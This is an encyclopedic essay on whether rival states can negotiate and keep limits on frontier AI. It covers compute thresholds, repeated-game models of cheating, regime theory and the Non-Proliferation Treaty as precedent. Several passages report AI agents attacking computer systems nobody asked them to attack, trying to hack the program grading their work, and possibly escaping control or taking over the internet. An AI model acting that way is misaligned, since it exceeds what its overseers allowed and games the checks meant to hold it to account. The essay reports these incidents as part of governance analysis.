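# Institutionalist optimism about global AI treaties and agencies

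## The claim and the argument behind it

Institutionalist optimism about artificial intelligence is the view that states, including rivals such as the United States and China, can negotiate limits on AI and keep them, and that treaties and standing international bodies help them do both. The name comes from international relations, where institutionalists hold that shared rules and organisations change what self-interested governments find worthwhile. In July 2023, early in the present AI boom, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global AI watchdog, as the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman noted in *The AI power paradox* (2023). Three years later, the two leading powers had moved to direct talks on the subject. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists AI among the topics of Xi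 Jinping's September visit to the White House.

The view has three parts: governments can agree on a limit, they can keep to it when leaders change or when they are tempted to break it, and a standing body makes both more likely than promises alone would. Someone who expects governments to sign and then cheat does not hold this view. Someone who thinks summits and private understandings would work as well as an agency does not quite hold it either, because they are optimistic about cooperation but see no special need for institutions.

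In the claim that governments can agree on an AI treaty, the useful reading of "can" is that governments that made a serious attempt would have a decent chance of success, and that their existing interests give them some reason to try. The second condition matters because governments can reach almost any agreement if they want it badly enough, so a view that simply assumed they wanted one would claim too little to be worth arguing about. A weaker reading, that an AI treaty involves no contradiction, is one nobody would dispute. A stronger reading, that governments probably will agree, is a forecast, and a person might reject it while thinking an agreement well within reach.

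A treaty is a written agreement between states, binding in international law on those that join it. States can often leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to withdraw from a treaty on that treaty's own terms, or whenever all the parties consent. An international agency is an organisation that states set up, usually by treaty, to do the work between summits, such as collecting reports, sending inspectors and hearing complaints. Writers on AI most often mention the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology.

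Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train or run such systems, measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ operations and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Regulators would rather base rules on what a system can do, but they often learn that only after training, or even after release, whereas they can know the planned compute beforehand.

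In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10²⁶ operations take roughly 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. That many chips fill a large building and draw tens of megawatts of power. They are hard to hide, which is why so many proposals for limiting AI start from compute.

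### Feasibility and danger

How dangerous AI is and whether states can agree to limit it are separate questions, and people combine the answers in different ways.

Wagman (2026), who once ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, is both alarmed and hopeful in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman argues that neither Washington nor Beijing gains from AI systems that copy themselves, evade oversight or help someone cause a biological catastrophe. The two governments could therefore agree in advance on warning signs and on which development work to slow when those signs appear. Wagman thinks they don't need to trust each other, provided that cheating can be detected and has serious enough consequences.

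Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was at least as alarmed in January 2026 and far less hopeful. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that nobody had a meaningful way to enforce a bargain on them.

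People who are less alarmed about AI do not necessarily have more faith in treaties. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about where the danger lies. Sarah Kreps locates it mainly in the long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), and suggests that a faster and more open race might make relations between states more stable. The editors report broad agreement among the contributors that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. Kreps does not call AGI safe, so her view fits only loosely in the "less dangerous" row below.

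The remaining combination is easier to find in practice than in argument. Governments in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted AI Principles in 2019. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It points out that the OECD principles grew out of ideas about responsible innovation, while proposals aimed at preventing catastrophe tend to borrow from nuclear governance. A government can endorse the OECD's text without believing that AI threatens anyone's survival. The principles are voluntary, however, so although they show that states can agree on something, they provide little evidence about whether states can make binding commitments.

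| | Cooperation seen as feasible | Cooperation seen as not feasible |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seen as very dangerous** | Wagman: rivals can agree on when to brake, without trusting each other | Amodei, January 2026: authoritarian states would not stop, and nobody could make them |
| **AI seen as less dangerous** | The OECD AI Principles, which Hatz traces to responsible innovation: shared norms without a premise of catastrophe | Kreps, in Kreps and colleagues: the main danger is uncertainty, and speed may reduce it; arms control is a poor fit |

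The two questions are logically independent, but beliefs about danger do affect what governments will accept. Finke observes that states came to tolerate nuclear inspections they might otherwise have found expensive and intrusive, because they believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. But the AI capabilities that frighten governments are also the ones they want. In January Amodei called this a trap, saying that AI is such a glittering prize that civilisation struggles to impose any restraint on it. Proof that AI is dangerous would therefore not settle whether states can limit it.

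Amodei's own change of mind illustrates the difference. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The last of the plan's three steps is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Amodei had come to favor pacing because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. These are reasons to want a limit more urgently, but they aren't evidence that Beijing would keep one, and Amodei asks for global coordination only "to the extent this is possible".

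### Four views that are easy to confuse with it

A wish for a pause is an opinion about what should happen, and many people hold some version of it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults said that AI is developing too fast. The respondents were not judging whether China would reciprocate. One can also be optimistic about institutions and think a pause hopeless. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that Washington and Beijing would both regard a pause as foolish unilateral disarmament, but in the same essay they proposed three overlapping regimes for AI (a regime is the principles, rules and procedures that states come to expect of each other in one area). One would establish the facts about risk, another would prevent an all-out arms race, and a third would manage disruption. Someone could also want governments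 to be able to slow AI research without wanting them to do so yet, and still sign a request like the one the think tank IFP reports from July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

Belief in world government is much more ambitious than institutionalism. Its closest nuclear precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946. According to Hatz, nations would have surrendered nuclear technology to an international organisation, which would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Institutionalists would let states keep their own laws and armed forces, and normally a right to leave. Finke gives a practical reason for asking less of states,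 arguing that a member is more likely to break an agreement that takes too much sovereignty from its members.

Realism directly opposes this optimism. Realists argue that because no authority stands above states, a government will keep a promise to a rival only while the promise suits it. They add that governments care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with the rival, so a bargain that benefits both sides can still fail if it helps one of them more. But concern about relative gains can determine the terms of a deal without ruling one out. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) accepts that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that Washington should be ready to use a threat, which Salib calls throttling, to encourage a mutual pacing deal.

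Others expect agreement, but only after a disaster. The scenario in josefely's essay begins after a "warning shot", an alarming event short of catastrophe, though the essay does not claim that nothing could happen without one. Hatz cites research that gives the crisis view some historical support. Between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the atomic bomb led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive. But the Baruch Plan failed in those same years, so a crisis is not enough to produce agreement. It is harder to say whether one is necessary. Optimists can grant that disasters make agreement more likely and still want to prepare the agreement first. Wagman goes further, arguing that a response may come too late if a model can already replicate itself or escape control.

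### Feasible for which limit?

A limit on AI is any agreed restriction on how people develop or use it, and some limits are far harder to achieve than others.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is an example of a ban on a single use. Outsiders could not easily check compliance, because the software sits inside the most secret systems a state owns. But weak checking does limited harm here, since neither government wants to hand that decision to a machine or would gain much by secretly doing so.

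A duty to report incidents is somewhat more demanding. States accepted one for nuclear accidents in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, in a convention that obliges them to notify others when radioactive material may cross a border. An AI counterpart might cover events like the one that alarmed Amodei, in which the agents also tried to hack the program grading their work. A government that reports such an event will be embarrassed and may reveal secrets. It will be tempted to keep quiet, and its rivals may not find out, but hiding an accident does not by itself put a country ahead.

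A cap on training is different because it restricts the very thing the powers are competing over. In the version Finke examines, states set a ceiling on the compute that may go into training an AI and raise it in steps as they meet agreed conditions. This would not amount to a pause, since systems would still improve through better data and algorithms. But a state that secretly broke the cap might gain a real lead. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that no party can switch off another's chips, which leaves damage to reputation as the main reason to comply. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, and members must be able to leave before an outsider who starts building can overtake them.

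Negotiators must also decide what to count. Belfield warned in 2024 that compute-based schemes would become much less useful if algorithms improved significantly. In December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to train a dangerous system. Negotiators could lower the threshold, but that would mean monitoring many more buildings.

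They could also set limits in a different unit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Measuring loss also requires access to the model, whereas an inspector can estimate the size of a data centre from outside.

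*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is at the far end of the range of proposals. It would restrict some AI research, deny chips to states outside the agreement, and allow members to escalate from sanctions to disrupting a forbidden project. Its drafters concede that the political will for the full agreement does not exist today, and they propose to begin with confidence-building and transparency and move toward it in steps.

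Evidence about one of these limits therefore generalizes poorly to the others. Amodei's January argument was about stopping or substantially slowing AI, so it doesn't apply to incident reports. Similarly, a working system of incident reports would be weak evidence that states could sustain a cap. Optimists are tempted to treat a case for the less demanding limits as a case for the stricter ones, and sceptics are tempted to dismiss milder limits because they have refuted a global halt. The hard test for optimism is a limit that requires a leading power to give up something it wants.

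### The argument in five premises

The optimist's case runs as follows.

1. Rival powers share an interest in some limit on AI.
2. International institutions can make cooperation between rivals stable.
3. States have already managed this with other dangerous technologies.
4. Other parties could check whether a state is keeping a limit on AI.
5. States could build a body that the leading powers would accept, and build it in time.

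The conclusion is that states can negotiate a limit on AI and keep it. The premise about history is evidence for the premise about institutions. If the famous precedents were flukes, the claim about institutions would rest on theory alone, which would weaken the case but not refute it. The other four premises must all be true. A reader who gives the first of them an 80% chance, and each later one 80% assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of all four at about 41%. They must also be true of the same limit. The argument fails if, for example, states share an interest in banning AI control of nuclear weapons but can only verify limits on large training runs.

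The dispute about shared interest is over which fear is stronger. Wagman thinks both governments fear losing control of AI enough to bargain. Bremmer and Suleyman judged in 2023 that each feared the other's lead more than the technology itself, and in September 2026 ABC News, in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, still reported that each saw the other as the problem. Even a shared interest is only a start. Wagman argues that restraint is rational only when each side has enough confidence that the other is restrained too. The premise about stability covers the theory of how institutions supply that confidence.

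Specialists disagree most sharply about verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the RAND collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to pry into a country's economic and military secrets to learn anything useful. They still propose cooperation through a cartel of leading states and companies, which would enforce standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, a narrower limit than a cap on training.

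Time may be the tightest constraint. Belfield, who sets out one of the fullest plans for an AI agency, expects such institutions to take "years or decades" to build. Amodei feared in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could be able to take over the entire internet. If both are right, the agency would be finished too late to address the first dangers. Belfield replies that the building is incremental and has already begun. That helps only if the early, partial steps restrain somebody before the agency exists.

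## How rival states can keep agreements without a world government

The claim that institutions can make cooperation between rivals stable comes from what political scientists call regime theory. Most of this work dates from the early 1980s, and much of it is about trade and money. Regime theorists accepted the realist premise that governments are selfish and have no authority above them, and asked why such governments still build institutions and obey them much of the time.

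### What a regime does

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner 1982) gives the standard definition of a regime, which has four parts. Principles are beliefs about how the world works and what is right, norms are general rights and obligations, rules are specific instructions, and procedures are how the parties make decisions together. States can change the rules and stay within the same regime, but they leave it if they abandon its principles and norms. An AI regime might rest on the norm that nobody trains a dangerous system in secret, and keep that norm while changing its compute threshold every year.

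Krasner distinguishes a regime from restraint that lasts only as long as it is convenient. In the Korean War the two sides observed some limits, such as not bombing certain sanctuaries. Krasner doesn't count these as a regime, because they rested on short-term calculation and changed when the calculation did. By that test, it is too early to tell whether the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons is more than convenient restraint, because neither government has had to give anything up to keep it.

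*The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane 1982) uses an argument from economics to explain why selfish governments would want lasting institutions. Ronald Coase had shown that parties can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if the law clearly assigns liability, everyone has perfect information, and bargaining costs nothing. None of these conditions holds between states. Keohane argued that states want regimes, which he saw as more like contracts than weak governments, because regimes can partly supply each missing condition.

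Keohane worked this out in detail in *After Hegemony* (1984). A standing forum with a secretariat makes bargaining easier, because diplomats don't have to settle the basic rules again whenever a problem comes up. It also links separate issues. Keohane imagines a government whose nut and bolt makers want protection from imports. A quota would be worthwhile if nuts and bolts were all that mattered. But it would break the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and other members might then be slower to open their markets to the country's semiconductors. So the government may decide against the quota even if it has no goodwill towards foreigners.

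Keohane thought information mattered most. A buyer who can't tell a good used car from a bad one will offer too little for the good one, so a sale that would have suited both sides never happens. A government bargaining with a secretive rival is in the buyer's position. American officials complained about their government's leaks, but Keohane saw an advantage in them because they let foreigners judge whether an American commitment was genuine. A closed government may struggle to prove its sincerity. If Beijing wanted an AI deal, its secrecy would be a disadvantage. An institution reduces the problem by setting a standard, comparing governments' conduct with it and giving every member the same facts, so a government's reputation has a factual basis.

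Keohane's theory is less encouraging about how regimes begin. They are easier to maintain than to create, because the obstacles they remove also make them hard to build. A dominant United States backed the International Monetary Fund and GATT, and the International Energy Agency followed a sudden oil crisis. Governments may keep an imperfect regime because they doubt they could build another, which would help an established AI agency much more than a new one.

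### Cheating when the game goes on

The prisoner's dilemma makes the argument precise. Two states have agreed on a limit, and in each round each state either keeps to it or cheats. Each gets 3 if both keep to it and 1 if both cheat. A state that cheats alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. In a single round, a state does better by cheating whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two rational states both cheat and get 1, although both would have preferred 3.

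Now suppose the two states play this game repeatedly. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff today. Each state keeps the limit until it sees the other cheat, then cheats forever. Keeping the limit yields 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − δ). Cheating yields 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the limit is at least as good as cheating when δ is 0.5 or more.

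If the other side needs four rounds to notice, a government that cheats gets 5 in each of those rounds before the punishment starts. Keeping the limit is then worthwhile only if δ⁴ is at least 0.5, which requires a δ of about 0.84 or more. If noticing takes twelve rounds, δ must be at least about 0.94. So a government with a δ of 0.7 will keep an agreement if its rival would discover cheating after one round, but break it if discovery would take four. An inspectorate helps by making discovery faster. It doesn't need an army or the power to impose fines, because the punishment is the other side's refusal to continue with the agreement.

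*Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a 1985 essay by Robert Axelrod and Keohane, names four things that lead governments to give the future more weight in present choices: long time horizons, stakes that stay regular from round to round, reliable information about what others are doing, and quick feedback when others change course. An inspectorate supplies the last two. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), Keohane and Martin quote the essay to show that one framework can cover both trade and security. They add that information should matter a great deal in security, since realists say that governments must assume the worst about intentions they can't see.

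The calculation shows that cooperation can last, not that it will start, because two states that both cheat forever are also in a stable position at any value of δ. It also assumes that nobody is accused falsely. With punishment this unforgiving, one mistaken report would end a deal that both sides were keeping. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, says that cooperation depends partly on being able to tell it from defection. Inspectors therefore have to be accurate as well as quick.

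### Cheating when one side can win for good

States in a trade dispute always have to deal with each other again, so a state that cheats can be punished later. A state that cheated on a cap on AI training might avoid punishment if its secret system put it so far ahead that no other state could punish it.

If δ is 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. Suppose a permanent win is worth 100 and cheating has a chance p of securing it. If the attempt fails, the other side notices after one round, and the cheating state gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round, worth 14 in total. Cheating is therefore worth 100p + 14(1 − p) on average, which is more than 30 once p exceeds 16/86, or about 19%. If the other side takes four rounds to notice a failed attempt, that attempt is worth nearly 24, and the critical chance falls to about 8%. The extra time probably raises p as well.

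Patience hardly helps cooperation here, whereas in the ordinary game a high enough δ can sustain cooperation despite any fixed delay in detection. A win worth 100 at this discount factor is equivalent to 10 in every round forever. If that stream stays fixed while δ rises towards 1, the critical chance rises only from 19% to 22%, because a more patient government also puts more value on winning forever.

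Even an honest party has a reason to cheat first if it suspects that its rival is tempted, because a decisive defeat may leave it unable to retaliate. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm and exploiting others brings little gain. A decisive AI lead would increase both the harm and the gain. It would also remove the regular stakes that Axelrod and Keohane list among the conditions that help cooperation. Similarly, in the formal model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more probable.

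A cap on training is the hardest case for the optimist. If a large enough secret run could decide the competition, the cap falls outside the ordinary repeated game, unlike a duty to report incidents. Inspectors would have to catch a violation while it was still unlikely to be decisive. That probably means catching the preparations, because it may be too late once the system is finished.

The value of 100 for a win is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If a win is worth 40, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above roughly 62%. A value around 40 makes more sense for people who expect AI to spread gradually, with rivals a few months apart, so this objection should worry them less than it worries people who expect one side to suddenly gain a lead that its rivals can't answer.

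### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is only one way to describe an AI race between two states. In a stag hunt, each hunter would rather help catch the stag than chase a hare, but only if the others help too. In an AI race of this kind, each state prefers shared restraint even to racing alone, and races only because it fears that the other will. In a deadlock, both states would rather race each other than restrain themselves together.

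| | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | What an institution can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Quick detection, so that cheating soon stops paying |
| **Stag hunt** | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Reassurance that the other side is restraining itself |
| **Deadlock** | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Very little, unless somebody changes the payoffs |

Two states in a race could be in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, and the race alone doesn't show which. An inspection agency may be enough in a stag hunt and useful in a prisoner's dilemma. In deadlock there would be nothing to inspect, because neither government would sign an agreement until something, such as the trade sanctions in the ozone treaty, made staying outside more expensive.

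Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every mental task, is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They borrow their assumptions from people who want America to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, know this, and care above all about survival. The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence arrived in a rapid leap, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, and if it undermined nuclear deterrence.

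But Katzke and Futerman argue that if all that is true, racing is extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the project survived, its owner would have a hastily developed system that could defeat a superpower and might escape control. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in command of it could overpower their own country's institutions. They conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to.

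The stag hunt row above uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers (their printed table works only if one reads the column player's payoff first). With those numbers, a state should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival is doing the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman can say that verification might be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff rises from 2 to 9, the game is still a stag hunt but the state needs 50% confidence, and at 11 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

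So the argument depends on how bad it would be to race alone and win. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and a government's view of that could change the payoff a lot. In the earlier game, a win was worth 100 and cooperation 30. If a win had a 10% chance of turning into a disaster, a government sure of winning would still prefer to cheat unless it counted the disaster as a loss of at least 600, six times the value of the prize. At a 1% chance, the loss would have to be 69 times the prize. Some leaders might judge human extinction to be that bad or worse, but that would deter them only if they believed the risk was real.

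The danger of concentrated power is a weaker part of the case. It should worry anyone attached to the American constitution, but a ruler who already governs without much opposition may see such power as an attraction, or at least not as a drawback.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how distrust alone can cause a race. Suppose the US government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, with results just as bad for America. If the government cares only about survival, it will build. It would stop if verification brought the 20% below 10%, which is much easier than bringing it to zero. The example depends on the US wanting nothing from superintelligence except safety from China's. A government that also wanted the benefits of superintelligence would need more reassurance or a different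 bargain.

### Paying the laggard in knowledge

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models one such bargain, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries with its pursuer in return for the pursuer agreeing to stop trying to catch up.

In one model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI, and one starts ahead. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both. One future discovery will be "transformative AI", but nobody knows which. The state that makes it first gains in every later period, while the other loses. At the end of each period, the leading state can share as much of its knowledge as it likes.

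Under the deal, the laggard stops researching. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the terms, the race resumes. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader is experimenting and the laggard receives designs that the leader has already tried.

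Whether both sides accept the deal depends on how far ahead the leader is. In the paper's main numerical example, the deal works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary advances in AI are valuable enough that the laggard would keep researching however far behind it fell, but not so valuable that no deal can compete with racing. When they are worth less, a distant laggard gives up. High stakes help make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty from 4 to 1, no gap produced a deal, because the leader no longer feared the race enough to share its discoveries to avoid it.

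Sharing knowledge can sustain a deal when cash payments would fail. If the leader paid cash, the gap would keep growing until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse at the outset. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep the deal. The deal can hold even when monitoring is poor. In one version of the model, the laggard can research in secret, but for some parameter values it still prefers not to, for instance when transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are very harmful. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, and the leader hands over knowledge on a fixed schedule instead.

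Stafford and Trager's model shows that an agreement can be self-enforcing, but it isn't a model of pacing, because the leader never slows its research. The deal removes a competitor and the accidents that competitor would have caused, while the laggard has to concede the largest prize. That fits badly with Salib's expectation that China will refuse permanent second place, and the model also implies that China should refuse if it is close behind. The bargain looks more suitable for countries further back, which is roughly how it worked in their historical case, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The model also has only two players and leaves out war and sabotage, which are central to Katzke and Futerman's account.

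### Relative gains

All of these games assume that a government cares only about its own payoff. Realists think this misunderstands rivalry. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) starts from five assumptions: no government stands above states, every state has some capacity to hurt the others, none can be certain of another's intentions, all want to survive, and all think strategically about how to survive. He argues that each state will therefore try to be the strongest and to stop any other from becoming so. States still cooperate, even frequently, but he concludes that their institutions reflect the distribution of power and have "minimal influence on state behavior".

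Joseph Grieco, another realist, had put the concern about relative gains into a formula in 1988. A state's satisfaction with an outcome is V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds being behind. This concern makes an equal bargain harder to sustain, but not impossible. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint leaves no gap, so it is still worth 3, but the value of cheating alone rises from 5 to 5 + 5k. With k at 1 and detection after one round, the discount factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.78.

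Concern about relative gains threatens unequal bargains more than equal ones. Suppose a deal would give China 2 and the United States 6, and without it each would get 1. China would sign if it cared only about its own payoff. If it also cared about the gap, with k at 1, the deal would be worth −2 to it and it would refuse. It would sign if negotiators could move the split to 4 and 4. As k grows without limit, each state cares only about the gap, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Krasner accepts that regimes are irrelevant in such a contest, and Keohane and Martin accept the same for two states whose interests conflict completely.

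Several scholars argue that k, the weight a state gives to relative gains, depends on circumstances. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states have no fixed preference for being ahead. They worry about a partner's larger gain when the partner could later turn it into force against them, and less when war would be too destructive to be worth it. Keohane and Martin also argue that the importance of relative gains depends on conditions such as the number of major powers and whether military technology favours attack or defence. They point out that Mearsheimer himself accepts that states worry less about relative gains when secure nuclear forces make aggression unattractive. They also cite Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains have little effect on cooperation when the absolute gains are substantial or when more than two states are involved.

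These replies are strong against a universal claim about relative gains, but weaker when applied to frontier AI. The contest has two leading powers, and some of the people who most want a limit also expect that advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, which was supposed to ease fears about relative gains. The remaining argument for cooperation is the size of the absolute gain, meaning the disaster that both sides would avoid. A government that expects AI to be less decisive can worry less about relative gains, but it may then see less reason to accept a limit at all.

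Keohane and Martin also reply that institutions can help with the distribution of gains as well as with cheating. Usually several bargains are possible, and each side prefers a different one. An institution can make one of them the obvious choice, and it can publish facts about who is gaining, as when members of an alliance disclose their military spending. An AI agency might do the same by reporting each country's total compute. Those figures could reassure rivals that neither side was pulling ahead, but if one was, the other would have a better-documented reason to leave.

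Mearsheimer wrote in 1990 that NATO might disintegrate without the Soviet threat. Keohane and Martin replied in 1995 that it was expanding. This counts against the idea that institutions merely mirror the balance of power. But NATO is an alliance of friendly states, so its survival is weak evidence about whether two rivals would keep limiting themselves for each other's benefit.

### What a good record of compliance proves

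Institutionalists can also point out that states mostly keep their promises. Keohane quotes the lawyer Louis Henkin, who wrote that almost all nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". If governments are that law-abiding, fears that they would cheat on an AI treaty look exaggerated.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disputed the inference in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* States choose which treaties to sign, and they may choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and his co-authors argued that the right measure of a treaty is its depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat and need stronger enforcement. The article criticized scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, who traced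 most violations to unclear rules and lack of capacity, and therefore preferred helping offenders to punishing them.

The repeated game supports the objection. Suppose a shallow treaty gives each side 1.5 per round, while cheating alone would bring 1.6 and having no treaty would bring 1. If cheating is detected after one round, a discount factor of about 0.17 is enough to sustain the treaty, so even a very short-sighted government would comply. The deeper agreement, which pays 3 for complying and 5 for cheating alone, needed 0.5. If short-sighted governments are common, the treaties in force will mostly be shallow and the record of compliance will look excellent, but we could infer almost nothing from it about how those governments would behave under a cap on AI training.

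Keohane's evidence only partly answers the objection. The United States followed the Bretton Woods monetary rules for some years even though they restricted its freedom of action, so the rules had some force against a very powerful member, but President Nixon broke with the system in August 1971. Keohane also describes how the United States got around the GATT rules without directly breaking them, by negotiating "voluntary" export restraints with its suppliers instead of imposing import quotas. The restraints were slower to negotiate and let in more imports than quotas would have, which shows that governments take some trouble to avoid an open violation. But the example also shows that a country can keep a good record while doing much of what the treaty was meant to prevent.

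Better evidence would be a treaty that made a powerful state give up something it would otherwise have kept. Stafford and Trager mention one candidate between rivals, START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. Under it, each side came down to about 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads after decades of increases. But the Cold War was ending as diplomats finished the treaty, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. Some of these cuts would probably have happened without a treaty, though nobody can say exactly how many.

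## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear inspectors as a precedent

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the optimists' best-known answer to the suspicion that governments sign only treaties that require little of them. More than 180 states have renounced nuclear weapons under it and agreed to let foreign inspectors check. The precedent supports optimism about AI treaties only if the NPT changed what some of those states did and whatever made it work could also work for AI.

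### The bargain

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty together. They presented identical texts in August 1967, while American troops in Vietnam were fighting an army that Moscow supplied. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970.

Members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and members able to share equipment and knowledge agreed to cooperate in doing so. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but without a deadline. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

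The two groups have unequal duties. States without weapons must put all their nuclear material under safeguards. These are the accounting and inspection measures the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. The five nuclear powers volunteer some of their plants. For 2024, the agency vouched only for material in "selected facilities" in those five countries, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

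### How safeguards work

A state starts by declaring its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, describes how the agency tightened this step. States could once wait to report a new plant until 180 days before material was due there, but now they must report it as soon as they decide to build it. Inspectors then visit to check that the plant matches the design.

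The accounting is much like a shop's stocktaking. Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should end with 1,020 kg. If a physical count finds only 1,012 kg, the other 8 kg are "material unaccounted for". Somebody may have taken them, but they may also be stuck in pipes and filters, or the measurements may be slightly off. The possible measurement error grows with the amount of plutonium handled. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, measurement error alone could reach 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

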